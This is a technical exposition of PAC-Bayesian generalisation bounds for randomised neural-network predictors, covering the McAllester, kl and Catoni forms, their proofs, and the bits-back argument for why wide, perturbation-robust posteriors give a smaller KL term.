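# Why wide posteriors and perturbation-robust parameters give tighter PAC-Bayesian bounds

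## Generalisation bounds for randomised predictors: the setting and the terms

A PAC-Bayesian bound is an upper limit on a randomised predictor's error on new data. It depends on the predictor's training error and on how far training moved the probability distribution over its parameters from one fixed beforehand. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 for guarantees that hold with high probability. The first PAC-Bayesian bounds date from the late 1990s. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) attributes much of the recent interest in them to their success with neural networks.

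Neural networks are a hard case for generalisation bounds. A network often has many more parameters (its weights) than training examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, start from the fact that such networks do well on new data even though they can also fit random labels. A network that has fitted random labels makes no errors on its training data but does no better than guessing on new data, so a low training error is not enough to guarantee good performance. Counting parameters does not help either, since a network that generalises and one that does not can have the same number. A guarantee has to use some further property of the particular network that training produced. One candidate is robustness, meaning that the network keeps working when random noise is added to its weights.

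### Risk, confidence and vacuous bounds

Suppose that n training examples are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and that new examples come from the same distribution. A predictor h takes an input and returns a label, and a loss function scores that label between 0 and 1. In classification, the loss is usually 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The *population risk* R(h) is the expected loss on a new example, the *empirical risk* R̂(h) is the average loss on the n training examples, and the *generalisation gap* is R(h) − R̂(h). We cannot compute R(h) because we don't know the distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, stresses that every result depends on independence, the one assumption here that a user cannot verify.

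Take first a single predictor that somebody chose before looking at the data. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to fall below its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The confidence parameter δ is the probability we allow of drawing a sample for which the inequality fails. The user sets it in advance, say at 0.01. In Langford's running example, a weather rule always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. At δ = 0.1, the two-sided version of the bound gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.50 for the rule's true error rate.

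This argument fails for a trained predictor, because the learner chooses h using the same data that R̂(h) averages over. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be picked. A bound for a trained predictor therefore has to hold for every predictor that training could have selected. This requirement makes the bound looser, and the result is often *vacuous*, meaning no better than the trivial limit of 100% error.

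### From counting predictors to weighting them

Let the learner choose from a finite set H of |H| predictors. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of them with a failure probability of δ/|H|. The chance that at least one of these inequalities fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances (this step is the *union bound*), and the sum is δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

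R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The term ln|H| accounts for choosing a predictor from H. It grows slowly, since squaring the number of predictors only doubles it, but networks have so many possible settings that it is still large. A million weights of 32 bits each allow 2 to the power of 32 million settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 60,000 training examples, the square root is about 13.6, far above the maximum loss of 1.

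Nothing requires an equal split of δ, however. Fix a probability distribution P over H in advance and allow predictor h a failure probability of δP(h). The shares still add up to δ, and the same argument gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This is the *Occam bound*. It no longer contains the size of H, so H can be countably infinite. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) interprets ln(1/P(h)) as the description length of h. In coding theory, an optimal code for P uses log₂(1/P(h)) bits to describe h, and the natural logarithm gives the same length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Conversely, as Langford explains, any self-terminating code that uses d bits for h defines a weight of 2^(−d). A predictor with a short description, in a code fixed beforehand, therefore gets a tighter bound. When P is uniform over a finite H, ln(1/P(h)) reduces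 to ln|H|.

In the weather example, suppose the 100 days were training data and the forecaster had given the "no rain" rule a weight of 0.1 before seeing them. Allowing for other rules widens the interval modestly, from 0.26–0.50 to 0.22–0.54. Keeping the bound tight is much harder for a network, whose description must fit into roughly 1,200 nats, a little over 200 bytes, to hold the square root at 0.1 with 60,000 examples.

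A cleverer argument cannot tighten the Occam bound in general, because Langford constructs learning problems on which its exact binomial version fails with probability at least δ − δ², nearly the full δ that the bound permits. The predictors in his construction err independently of one another. He also describes the opposite extreme, in which every predictor in H is the same function and the union bound counts a single event |H| times. Neighbouring settings of a network's weights are plausibly closer to this second case, since a small change to one weight leaves most predictions unchanged. The Occam bound cannot exploit this overlap. It also gives no useful guarantee for real-valued weights under a smooth P, because each exact setting then has probability zero and ln(1/P(h)) is infinite.

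### McAllester's bound

The way out is to give up on bounding a single h. Let Q be a distribution over predictors that the learner chooses after seeing the data. The *Gibbs predictor* draws a fresh h from Q for each prediction, and R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the averages of R(h) and R̂(h) over such draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

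The square root is the *complexity term*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over h drawn from Q, where Q(h) and P(h) are probabilities, or densities if the parameters are continuous. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q puts probability where P has none.

If Q puts all its mass on one predictor h, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)) and the bound reduces to the Occam bound, apart from a small extra term in n. Spreading Q over more predictors can tighten the bound by reducing the KL term. If P is uniform over M predictors and Q is uniform over k of them, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(M/k), so each doubling of k saves one bit. Lotfi and colleagues explain the saving as "bits back". Encoding a particular draw from Q takes some number of bits on average, but a sender who doesn't care which draw is sent can use the choice to encode another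 message, and so recovers some of those bits. McAllester expects the bound for a spread-out Q to be tighter when Q covers exponentially many models with similar empirical error. The similarity matters because R̂(Q) is the average empirical error over draws from Q, so bad predictors raise it.

KL is the largest part of the complexity term. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the term ln(2√n/δ) is about 10.8, and alone it would add less than one percentage point to the bound on the error rate. A KL of 1,200 nats adds 10 points, and a KL of 5,000 nats adds 20. If KL exceeds 2n, which is 120,000 nats here, the bound is vacuous whatever the training error.

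The theorem took its present form in stages. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, treated the case in which Q is P restricted to a set of predictors and rescaled. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, allowed any Q. The 2003 paper has (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2)/(2n − 1) under the root. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which first circulated in 2004, supplied the term ln(2√n) for n of at least 8, halving an earlier logarithmic dependence on n. Maurer calculates that, with 10,000 examples, this reduces a bound's failure probability from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, state the combined version and derive it by loosening a sharper inequality published by Langford and Seeger in 2001. The sharper inequality compares R̂(Q) and R(Q) by the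 KL divergence between two coins with those biases, and loosening it weakens the bound most when the error rate is small. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) still starts from the sharper form.

The literature calls P the *prior* and Q the *posterior*, though neither has to be Bayesian. The prior must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound, but it need not express anybody's belief. A badly chosen P makes the KL large and the bound loose, but the inequality still holds. Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks for this reason. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) describes the appeal of combining an informative prior, which can encode what somebody expects of the problem, with a guarantee that holds for any data distribution. Because the bound covers all Q at once, the learner may find Q by any procedure, including direct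 minimisation of the right-hand side. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues conclude that it generally makes no sense to ask whether such a Q approximates the true posterior, because there is no true posterior to approximate.

McAllester also derived the Q that minimises the bound. For a finite class, it multiplies the prior weight of each h by exp(−βR̂(h)) for some β ≥ 0, then normalises. Under mild conditions, a simpler Q is nearly optimal for continuous parameters. It restricts P to the predictors whose empirical risk lies in a window of width 1/n and rescales it. KL(Q‖P) is then the negative log of the window's prior probability, so the best attainable bound depends on how much prior probability lies at low training error. A broad region of decent parameter settings therefore tightens the bound much more than a single excellent setting surrounded by bad ones.

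These guarantees apply to the randomised Gibbs predictor, but most people who train a network want to use one fixed set of weights. Extending the guarantees to a fixed predictor requires a separate step, *derandomisation*, which has its own drawbacks.

### Three meanings of "concentrated"

Discussions of these bounds use "concentrated" in three senses that are easy to confuse, partly because concentration helps in one sense and hurts in another.

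A sample average concentrates when it is very likely to lie close to its mean. Hoeffding's inequality is a *concentration inequality*, and Seldin describes such inequalities as the main statistical tool for controlling the error of an empirical estimate. The bound depends on them, and they are also why n appears in the denominator.

A posterior Q is concentrated when it puts most of its probability in a small region of parameter space. McAllester uses the word this way for a Q that sits on one predictor. Concentrating Q raises KL(Q‖P), which loosens the bound. The opposite is a wide posterior, and the usual measure is the *posterior width* σ, the standard deviation of Q in each parameter direction. Concentrating the prior P around the place where Q ends up can instead lower KL(Q‖P), but P must be chosen without the data used for the bound.

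A *predictive distribution* is the distribution over data or labels obtained by averaging over the parameters, under either P or Q. It is concentrated when most of its probability falls on a few outcomes, which is good only if those outcomes are the right ones. A wide posterior can produce a concentrated predictive distribution. For example, if a network's output does not depend on one of its weights, Q can keep P's wide distribution for that weight, and draws that differ only in that weight will agree on every label. If the weights are independent under both P and Q, that weight also adds nothing to KL.

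### From robustness to test performance

The argument for wide posteriors is that robust parameters permit a wide posterior, a wide posterior lowers KL(Q‖P), and a lower KL tightens the bound. A tight bound may or may not explain why the network does well on new data. Alquier summarises most of this argument by remarking that flatter minima lead to tighter bounds. A flat minimum is a low-loss parameter setting around which the loss rises only slowly. These claims about posterior width, KL, the bound and performance on new data require different kinds of evidence.

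Any posterior can be wide, but if noise of width σ ruins the network, R̂(Q) rises by more than the complexity term falls, and the bound does not tighten. Experimenters can check a network's tolerance to noise by adding noise to the trained weights and measuring the loss. Theorems that include this tolerance in the bound are also relevant, as are counterexamples, because the tolerance depends on the scale used to measure the weights. An early application concerned dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Dropouts* (2014) begins from the intuition that a network robust to such perturbations should do better on novel inputs, and gives a bound in which a dropout rate of α multiplies a penalty on the squared size of the weights by 1 − α.

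When P and Q are Gaussian, the KL has a closed formula. The KL falls as Q widens, but only until Q is as wide as P.

McAllester's inequality is a proven theorem, and it shows that lowering the KL term lowers the bound if R̂(Q) stays fixed. The theorem still holds when the bound is vacuous, so finding out whether the bound is useful requires computing it for an actual network and data set.

The step from a tight bound to an explanation is the most doubtful. A bound limits the risk only from above, so a network with a loose bound may still do well. A tight bound, in turn, need not identify causes. Langford calls the bound from a held-out test set "essentially, perfectly tight", but it does not explain why a network works. Lotfi and colleagues make a related objection to *data-dependent priors*, which are learned from part of the data. They find that such a prior, tested by itself on the remaining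 data, already achieves error bounds competitive with the full PAC-Bayesian ones, so the PAC-Bayesian part adds little to the explanation. Proofs cannot settle whether a bound explains generalisation. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that vary flatness or the KL term and check whether test error follows.

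## Proofs: how a concentration inequality becomes a PAC-Bayesian bound

McAllester's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality from one predictor, fixed in advance, to every posterior at once. The proof below has four steps, and only the first uses a fact about sample averages. Using a stronger fact in that step gives a tighter bound for the same KL(Q‖P), which is how most later bounds were derived.

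### The proof in four steps

Fix one predictor h and write ℓᵢ(h) for its loss on example i. The gap R(h) − R̂(h) is the average of the n independent terms R(h) − ℓᵢ(h), each of which has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's lemma says that E exp(λX) ≤ exp(λ²/8) for any such term X and any number λ. Seldin proves it by replacing the exponential curve with the straight line above it, which reduces X to a variable with two values, and then using the fact that a variable with two values one unit apart has variance at most 1/4. Independence lets us multiply the n exponential moments. With λ/n in place of λ, this gives

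E exp( λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) ) ≤ exp( λ²/(8n) ),

where E averages over training samples.

Next, average over predictors. The inequality holds for each h, so it also holds on average when we draw h from the prior P. Everything here is non-negative, so we may take the two averages in either order. Define

Z = E_P exp( λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) − λ²/(8n) ).

Z depends on the training sample but not on any posterior, and its mean over samples is at most 1.

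The third step applies Markov's inequality. A non-negative variable with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so Z ≤ 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The last step moves the statement from P to Q. For any function φ of the predictor and any Q, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

E_Q φ ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P exp(φ).

To prove it, let P_φ be the distribution obtained by multiplying P by exp(φ) and normalising. Writing out the definition of KL gives KL(Q‖P_φ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q φ + ln E_P exp(φ), and the left side is never negative. Equality holds when Q = P_φ. Alquier traces the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback, and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976.

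Now take φ(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) − λ²/(8n). Then ln E_P exp(φ) is ln Z, which is at most ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Rearranging gives, for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

The proof needs no union bound over posteriors because its only random event, Z ≤ 1/δ, does not involve Q, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula holds algebraically for every Q. The learner may therefore search for Q by any procedure.

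The proof also shows why a wide posterior helps. Let Q be P restricted to a region with prior probability p, so that KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p), and suppose the average gap R − R̂ in that region is g. The region then contributes at least p·exp(λg) to the prior average of exp(λ(R − R̂)), which Markov's inequality bounds. A single parameter setting with p = e^(−1000) can have a large gap by luck and barely change this average, but the same gap averaged over a region with p = e^(−10) would raise it much more, because the region contains far more of the prior.

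### Why the prior must not depend on the data

The second step fails if P depends on the sample, because Hoeffding's lemma applies only to a predictor fixed independently of the data. In an extreme case, a network has memorised random binary labels, and P and Q both put all their mass on that network. The KL and the training error are then both zero, so the bound on the error rate would be near zero, although the true error rate is one half.

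*Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (Catoni, 2007) identifies the best prior for a given learning algorithm as the average of the posterior Q over all the training samples that might have occurred. With this prior, the expected KL equals the mutual information between the sample and the parameters drawn from Q, which measures how much information the parameters contain about the sample. Any other fixed prior P adds the KL divergence of the average posterior from P.

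Nobody can compute this ideal prior without knowing the data distribution. But the theorem lets P depend on the unknown distribution, as long as it does not depend on the sample. Catoni uses this in a technique he calls localisation, which weights a known prior by exp(−βR(h)) to favour predictors with low population risk, then bounds the resulting KL by a quantity computable from the data. Alquier knew of no application of localisation to neural networks. He also reports a 2018 theorem by Dziugaite and Roy that lets the prior depend on the sample to a limited extent. If replacing one training example changes the prior probability of any set by a factor of at most e^η, the bound still holds with extra terms that vanish as η goes to zero.

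### Choosing λ

The right side of the bound is smallest at λ = √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), where the last two terms combine into √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). That would be McAllester's bound without its ln(2√n) term. We cannot substitute this value, because λ must be fixed before the sample is drawn and the best λ depends on the KL of a posterior chosen afterwards. Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor avoids this difficulty because, as Seldin points out, the best λ there does not depend on the sample.

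One remedy is to prove the bound for each λ in a finite grid, dividing δ among them, and use whichever λ turns out best. With the grid 1, 2, …, n, this adds ln n to the KL. A geometric grid, which Alquier credits to Langford and Caruana (2002), adds only about ln ln n. With n = 60,000, one of thirteen powers of e is within a factor of √e (about 1.65) of the best λ whenever the bound is non-vacuous. Missing the best λ by that factor raises the complexity term by 13%, and dividing δ by thirteen adds 2.6 nats to the KL. A finer grid gets closer to the best λ but adds slightly more to the KL.

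Another remedy is to average Z over a fixed distribution of λ before applying Markov's inequality. The average still has mean at most 1, and no λ remains in the result. One can also replace λ(R − R̂) in the exponent with a function that has no free parameter, as the sharper inequality of Langford and Seeger does.

### Sharper inequalities at the same KL

Hoeffding's lemma uses only the range of the loss, so its bound must hold even when the variance is 1/4, the value for a classifier that errs half the time. A classifier with a 3% error rate has a loss variance of about 0.029, so its training error is much less noisy than in that worst case.

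The Langford–Seeger form measures the gap by the KL divergence between two coins,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Maurer proved that E exp(n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))) is at most 2√n for every h. For a 0–1 loss it is also at least √n, so this step leaves little to improve. The rest of the proof goes through with φ(h) = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). It needs one addition, the convexity of kl, to pass from the average of kl over Q to the kl of the averages. The result is

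kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

To use it, search numerically for the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², recovers the square-root form.

Suppose that R̂(Q) = 0.03 and KL(Q‖P)/n = 0.1, and ignore the logarithmic term. For the same network, prior and posterior, the square-root form gives a bound of 0.03 + √0.05, or about 0.25, while inverting kl gives 0.17.

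The two bounds differ most at low training error. At R̂(Q) = 0, kl(0‖p) equals −ln(1 − p), so the kl bound is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.095, while the square-root bound is 0.22. In this case, the kl bound's complexity term shrinks like KL/n instead of √(KL/n). At R̂(Q) = 0.5, the two bounds are nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.72.

Catoni's form comes from computing the exponential moment of a coin exactly. For any β > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q,

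R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −βR̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^(−β)).

Earlier versions of Catoni's work used a Bernstein bound at this point, and he found that the exact calculation gave "simpler and tighter results". In his running example, a single fixed classifier errs on 200 of 1,000 examples. At δ = 0.01, his bound on its error rate is 0.2402, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.248. The PAC-Bayesian version has no ln(2√n) term, but β, like λ, must be fixed in advance or chosen from a grid.

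The kl form is considered awkward to optimise, so people often train with a looser formula. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024), for instance, uses McAllester's bound for training and kl-based bounds for the final evaluation. Alquier derives two other explicit formulas from the kl form. The first, from Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013), is R̂ + √(2R̂c) + 2c, where c is the right side of the kl inequality. The second, from Thiemann and colleagues (2017), is R̂/(1 − λ/2) + c/(λ(1 − λ/2)), which holds simultaneously for all λ between 0 and 2 and is easy to minimise over λ and Q. The table compares the bounds at R̂(Q) = 0.03, again without logarithmic terms.

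| Form of the bound | KL/n = 0.1 | KL/n = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (McAllester) | 0.254 | 0.101 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 0.307 | 0.074 |
| Thiemann and colleagues, best λ | 0.256 | 0.066 |
| Catoni, β = 1 | 0.193 | 0.062 |
| kl, inverted numerically | 0.171 | 0.061 |

The two explicit formulas give tighter bounds than the square-root formula when KL/n is small, but looser ones when KL/n is 0.1, which is 6,000 nats for 60,000 examples. Evaluating the bound with the kl form therefore makes sense whichever formula guided the training.

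Evaluating the bound involves one more concentration inequality, because R̂(Q) is an average over infinitely many parameter settings and in practice one estimates it from m predictors drawn from Q. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* bounds the estimation error by applying the kl inequality again, with (1/m) ln(1/δ′) on the right side. This bound has no KL term because Q is fixed before the sampling starts.

Bernstein's inequality brings in the variance directly. If V(h) is the variance of the loss of h, the bound for a fixed λ becomes

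R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (λ/n)·g(λ/n)·E_Q V(h) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ,

where g(x) = (eˣ − 1 − x)/x² is close to 1/2 for small x. V(h) is unknown, so Tolstikhin and Seldin replace it with the variance in the sample plus a correction. For a 0–1 loss this adds little, since the error rate determines the variance and the kl form already exploits that. It helps more when the loss takes intermediate values. A predictor whose loss is exactly 0.5 on every example has zero variance, but the kl form treats it like a fair coin. Seldin's 2026 textbook also covers a "split-kl" inequality for such losses, which writes the loss as a sum of coins and applies kl to each.

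### How much room is left

The square-root, kl and Catoni forms all follow from one theorem of Germain and colleagues (2009), in which the user picks any convex function Δ(q, p) to measure the gap between empirical and population risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

Δ( R̂(Q), R(Q) ) ≤ (1/n) [ KL(Q‖P) + ln( I(n)/δ ) ],

where I(n) is the largest value that E exp(nΔ) can take when the losses are coin flips. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, asked which Δ gives the tightest bound.

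For any one data set, no Δ gives a tighter bound than Catoni's form with the best β, which equals the kl bound without the ln(2√n) term. This is not a valid bound, because the best β depends on the data and β must be chosen before seeing them, but it limits how tight a bound the proof technique can give. In expectation over data sets, no Δ fixed in advance gives a tighter bound than the kl bound without the ln(2√n) term.

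The remaining gap is small for large samples. Chernoff's inequality for one predictor, combined with a union bound, gives the Occam bound. Foong and colleagues show that when Q is a point mass, the right side of the kl bound is larger than that of the Occam bound by exactly ln(2√n)/n. This difference is 0.0001 with 60,000 examples, but with 30 examples it is 0.08, almost as large as KL/n in the worked case above. They left open whether some Δ can remove the term for every distribution of data sets, a question close to one that Langford posed in 2002.

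A second source of looseness, separate from the logarithm, is the gap between Chernoff's inequality and the exact binomial tail. For a 0–1 loss and a fixed predictor, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the exact tail gives a tighter bound than Chernoff's inequality. When Q = P, the theorem of Germain and colleagues can at best match Chernoff's inequality, so matching the binomial tail would need a different proof.

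Foong and colleagues also measured how much this matters, using synthetic one-dimensional classification problems with about 30 to 60 data points. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such problems to choose the prior, the posterior and Δ to minimize the bounds. The learned Δ, Catoni's form and the kl bound without its logarithm gave nearly identical values, so a better Δ could have tightened the bounds very little. When 40% of the data went to building the prior, the best PAC-Bayesian bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff bound from a held-out test set. The binomial test-set bound was tighter still, but at the same 40% split, the classifiers trained for it had about twice the true error of the PAC-Bayesian ones.

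### Betting games and bounds for every sample size

More recent work proves concentration inequalities by imagining a gambler. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) traces the betting framework to Jean Ville in 1939 and John Kelly in 1956. It credits Jun and Orabona (2019) with the idea of using betting algorithms to derive new concentration inequalities.

For a fixed predictor h, let the outcome of round t be cₜ = R(h) − ℓₜ(h), which lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero. A gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets a fraction β of their current wealth each round, so their wealth after n rounds is the product of the factors 1 + βcₜ. The game is fair, so expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching wealth 1/δ is at most δ. A sample whose training losses run far below R(h) is therefore unlikely, because most of the outcomes would be positive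 and a gambler with a positive β would become rich.

The best β is known only in hindsight, but *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) explains that some betting algorithms, without knowing it, end with at least the wealth of the best fixed fraction divided by a polynomial in n. The logarithm of the best fixed-fraction wealth is therefore at most ln(1/δ) plus a multiple of ln n, with high probability. Averaging the algorithm's wealth over P and applying Donsker–Varadhan extends this bound to every Q, with KL(Q‖P) added. Since ln(1 + x) is at least x − x² for x near zero, the log wealth is at least βΣcₜ − β²Σcₜ² for small β. The bound therefore accounts for the spread of the losses without a separate variance estimate, and *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* recovers the empirical Bernstein form by loosening its main result.

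McAllester's bound holds only for a sample size n fixed in advance, so someone who recomputes it as data arrive and stops when it looks good loses the guarantee. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) removes this restriction with supermartingales, random processes whose expected next value is never above their present value. Let S(h) be the sum of R(h) − ℓᵢ(h) over the first t examples. By Hoeffding's lemma, exp(λS(h) − λ²t/8) is a supermartingale that starts at 1, and so are its averages over P and over λ. Ville's inequality, which holds for all t at once, can therefore replace Markov's, and the other steps stay the same.

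The recipe demonstrates the averaging over λ with a Gaussian distribution. With Hoeffding's lemma and a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 4, the integral has a closed form, and the bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (1 + 1/t)·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(√(t+1)/δ)) / (2t) )

for every Q and every sample size t simultaneously. At t = 60,000 and δ = 0.01 the logarithm is 10.1, slightly less than the 10.8 in the fixed-sample version. So the freedom to stop at any time costs nothing noticeable in the square-root form, and the grid over λ has gone as well.

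*Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) provides many of the tools for these proofs and compares its results with the classical inequalities of Bernstein, Hoeffding and Freedman. Freedman's inequality allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, as bounds for language models must.

### Heavy-tailed losses and divergences other than KL

All the proofs so far need a finite exponential moment, which a bounded loss always has. For some unbounded losses, this is a mild assumption. If E exp(λ(R(h) − ℓᵢ(h))) ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for some s, the same four steps prove the bound with λs²/(2n) in place of λ/(8n). For heavy-tailed losses, the exponential moment can be infinite, and Donsker–Varadhan then gives only an infinite upper bound.

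Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, collect and extend the substitutes. One that was already known uses the χ² divergence, the average of (Q/P − 1)² under P:

E_Q φ ≤ √( (χ²(Q‖P) + 1)·E_P φ² ).

It requires only a second moment. If every predictor's loss has variance at most s², taking φ = R − R̂ and applying Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

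R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + s·√( (χ²(Q‖P) + 1) / (nδ) ).

The χ² bound covers losses that the KL bounds cannot handle, but it is much looser. It depends on 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ) and, worse, on χ² + 1, which is always at least exp(KL). With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the complexity term exceeds s once the KL passes 6.4 nats. For bounded losses, Ohnishi and Honorio derive a bound that grows with the fourth root of χ² and with ln(1/δ). Ignoring constants, this raises the KL limit to about 19 nats. The KL of a neural-network posterior often runs to thousands of nats, so these results extend the theory but do not yet help certify networks.

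*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* instead replaces KL with a smaller divergence for bounded quantities. It uses the betting argument to derive a bound that, up to logarithmic terms, has the product of KL and the total variation distance under the square root. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same set. It is at most 1, and the gain is large when it is small, which happens when Q moves only a small share of the prior's probability. When the posterior is much narrower than the prior, the total variation between them is close to 1, so the new bound improves little on the KL bound.

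### Proving concentration by adding noise

The argument can also be reversed, using a posterior to prove concentration inequalities that have nothing to do with learning. Olivier Catoni and Ilaria Giulini did this for random vectors and matrices, and Nikita Zhivotovskiy for sums of independent random matrices. Alquier notes a similar use in robust estimation of means and covariances. Suppose X̄ is the average of n independent Gaussian vectors with mean μ and covariance Σ. The length of X̄ − μ is the largest value of ⟨v, X̄ − μ⟩ over unit vectors v, so a bound on it must hold for all directions at once. The proof perturbs each direction with Gaussian noise, so that Q is N(v, σ²I), and takes P to be N(0, σ²I). The noise has mean zero, so averaging over Q leaves ⟨v, X̄ − μ⟩ unchanged, and KL(Q‖P) is 1/(2σ²) whatever the dimension. Increasing σ lowers the KL but adds σ² tr Σ to the variance term,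 where tr Σ is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ. Setting σ² = ‖Σ‖/tr Σ, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue, gives a bound in which the dimension does not appear, ‖X̄ − μ‖ ≤ 2√((tr Σ/2 + ‖Σ‖ ln(1/δ))/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. Choosing σ involves the same compromise as choosing the width of a network's posterior, with the variance term in the role of the training error.

### A valid bound can still be useless

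The proofs show that the bound is valid for every Q at once, but they do not determine R̂(Q) or KL(Q‖P) for a particular network. Robustness to perturbation affects the bound only through R̂(Q), although other theorems, some of which use Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities, include it explicitly.

In an example from Alquier, a network with 100 hidden units takes images of 100 by 100 pixels and has 1,000,100 weights, each either −1 or +1. Suppose that one setting of these weights classifies all 10,000 training images correctly. With a uniform prior and Q concentrated entirely on that setting, the KL is about 693,000 nats. Changing the inequality does not help, because even without its logarithmic term, the kl form only bounds the error rate by 1 minus roughly 10^(−30).

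A wide posterior could tighten the bound. With zero training error, the kl form without its logarithm gives a bound of 50% when the KL is n ln 2, or one bit per training example. If Q is uniform over k of the 2^(1,000,100) possible networks, k must be at least 2^(990,100) to reach that bound, and all k networks must classify the training images correctly. We can't determine from a concentration inequality whether that many such networks exist.

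## Exact calculation: why a wider posterior has a smaller complexity term

Concentration inequalities leave the size of KL(Q‖P) open, but for simple distributions we can calculate it exactly. The definition splits into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q ln(1/P(h)) − H(Q), where H(Q) = E_Q ln(1/Q(h)).

The first part is the average description length of a predictor drawn from Q, in the code that P defines. The second part, H(Q), is the *entropy* of Q, which is zero when Q puts all its mass on one member of a countable class and grows as Q spreads out. Seldin calls it a "bonus" for avoiding selection. It accounts for the bit saved each time Q spreads over twice as many equally good predictors.

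For continuous parameters, P(h) and Q(h) are densities, so the entropy can be negative. Each part also depends on the units in which we measure the weights, but the units cancel in the difference.

### Bits back

The "bits back" explanation of the entropy term is older than PAC-Bayesian theory. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace it to Wallace in 1990 and then to Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. Hinton and van Camp wanted to fix a weakness of weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights. In coding terms, weight decay gives longer codes to weights that are improbable under a Gaussian prior, but it encodes every weight with the same fine precision. They call this "a terrible waste of bits", because some weights can be very imprecise without affecting the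 network's predictions much.

In their argument, a sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The two have agreed on an architecture, a learning algorithm and a prior P for each weight. The sender trains the network to get a distribution Q for each weight, then uses a string of random bits to draw a precise weight w from Q, rounded to a very fine tolerance t. Sending w in the code for P takes −ln t − ln P(w) nats. The sender also transmits the network's errors, so the receiver can reconstruct every correct output. The receiver now has the whole training set and can run the same learning algorithm to get the same Q. The receiver can then work out from Q and w which random bits the sender used.

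Those bits amount to −ln t − ln Q(w) nats, and they could have carried another message, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the description length. This leaves ln(Q(w)/P(w)), whose average over Q is the KL. The tolerance t cancels, so finer rounding does not increase the net description length.

Suppose one weight has prior N(0, 1), a posterior mean of 0.1 and a tolerance of one millionth. If the posterior width is 0.5, the sender transmits 21.4 bits on average and the receiver recovers 21.0 random bits, so the net length is about 0.5 bits. If the width is 0.1, the sender transmits 21.3 bits but the receiver recovers only 18.7, so the net length is 2.6 bits. The transmitted messages are almost equally long, but the wide posterior gives a shorter net length because drawing a weight from it uses more random bits, all of which the receiver recovers.

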